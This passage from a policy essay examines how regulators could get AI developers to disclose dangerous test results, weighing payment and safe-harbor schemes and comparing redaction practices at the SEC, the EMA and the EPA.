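The government could also pay for the redacted report. Any payment above 2.5 would be enough, but the government doesn't know that figure, and the developer has a reason to claim that it is 20. A fixed fee for each finding avoids this dispute but rewards companies for splitting one finding into five. Still, a company that is paid to disclose bad results has less reason to avoid looking for them than one that must disclose them without payment.

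Legal protection can also reduce a developer's loss from reporting results. Those results could expose the company to lawsuits, so Kolt and colleagues propose a safe harbor, a rule that protects a company from liability arising from its participation. If the redacted report would add 10 in expected legal costs, the developer's loss would rise from 2.5 to 12.5, and a safe harbor covering those costs would bring it back to 2.5.

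Legal protection for companies that report a dangerous model harms the public if it is too broad. A company that no longer has to compensate the people its model injures has less reason to repair it. A narrower rule could stop courts from punishing the company for reporting but leave it liable for the injury.

### Who decides what is competitive?

All these methods require someone to separate the useful part from the competitive part, usually the developer. The developer knows the most about what rivals could use, but it also benefits if an embarrassing finding passes for a trade secret.

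American companies have a similar choice when they file important contracts with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). They may redact terms that are not material to investors and would harm the company competitively if disclosed. Since 2019 they have not needed the SEC's permission to do so. SMU's *Redacted* (2023) reports that redactions became 23 percent more frequent after the change. Some of the additional redactions may have been legitimate ones that companies had not previously thought worth the paperwork.

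But Thompson, Urcan and Yoon (2022) found in *Do Companies Redact Material Information From Confidential SEC Filings?* that share prices took longer to absorb information after companies filed redacted contracts, and that insiders traded more. The increase in insider trading was larger after 2019. Redactions meant to protect companies from competitors may therefore also have helped insiders profit at other investors' expense.

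Requiring permission did not fully solve the problem either. *Do Firms Redact Information from Material Contracts to Conceal Bad News?* (Bao, Kim and Su, 2022) found that companies asked the SEC for confidential treatment more often when unusually many investors were betting against their shares, which the study used as a sign that managers knew something bad. The pattern was stronger where companies faced less risk of lawsuits and less outside monitoring. This is a correlation, but it is what one would expect if some managers used competitive secrecy to hide bad news.

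A regulator with enough staff and authority can be much stricter. The European Medicines Agency (2023) reported on 46 sets of clinical documents that it published during the Covid-19 pandemic. Companies proposed commercial redactions in seven, and the agency accepted some in three. The redactions affected 21 pages, or 0.01 percent of the total. The agency rejected the others because the information was already public or the company had not justified its claim. Pink Sheet's *EMA Rejects 76% Of Requests To Label Info In Clinical Reports* describes similar strictness with earlier requests. This openness is less risky for drug companies than for AI developers, since patents often protect a drug even after its trial results are public.

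The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had the authority to question chemical companies' secrecy claims but lacked the staff. In 2005 GAO, Congress's audit office, found that companies claimed that much of their data was confidential and that the EPA could not challenge large numbers of claims. The Environmental Defense Fund, a campaign group, describes a report that found companies claimed secrecy more often as they learned that doing so had little consequence.

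Some of those claims removed the detail that made a warning useful. The law required companies to report evidence that a chemical posed a substantial risk, but companies often kept the chemical's name confidential. According to EPA figures cited by the Environmental Defense Fund, companies did this for more than 40 percent of the hundreds of chemicals in reports from 2006 to 2009. The public learned that a chemical was dangerous but not which one to avoid. Similarly, an AI report that describes a serious failure without naming the model or the safeguard would be of little help to customers.

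GAO notes that Congress later made companies renew their secrecy claims after a set period. Renewal helps with claims that were once valid and no longer are, but does little about claims that were false from the start. There are far fewer frontier developers than chemical companies, so an AI regulator would have fewer claims to check. It would still need staff who could tell a training secret from an embarrassing result, and the developers employ many of the people best able to do so.
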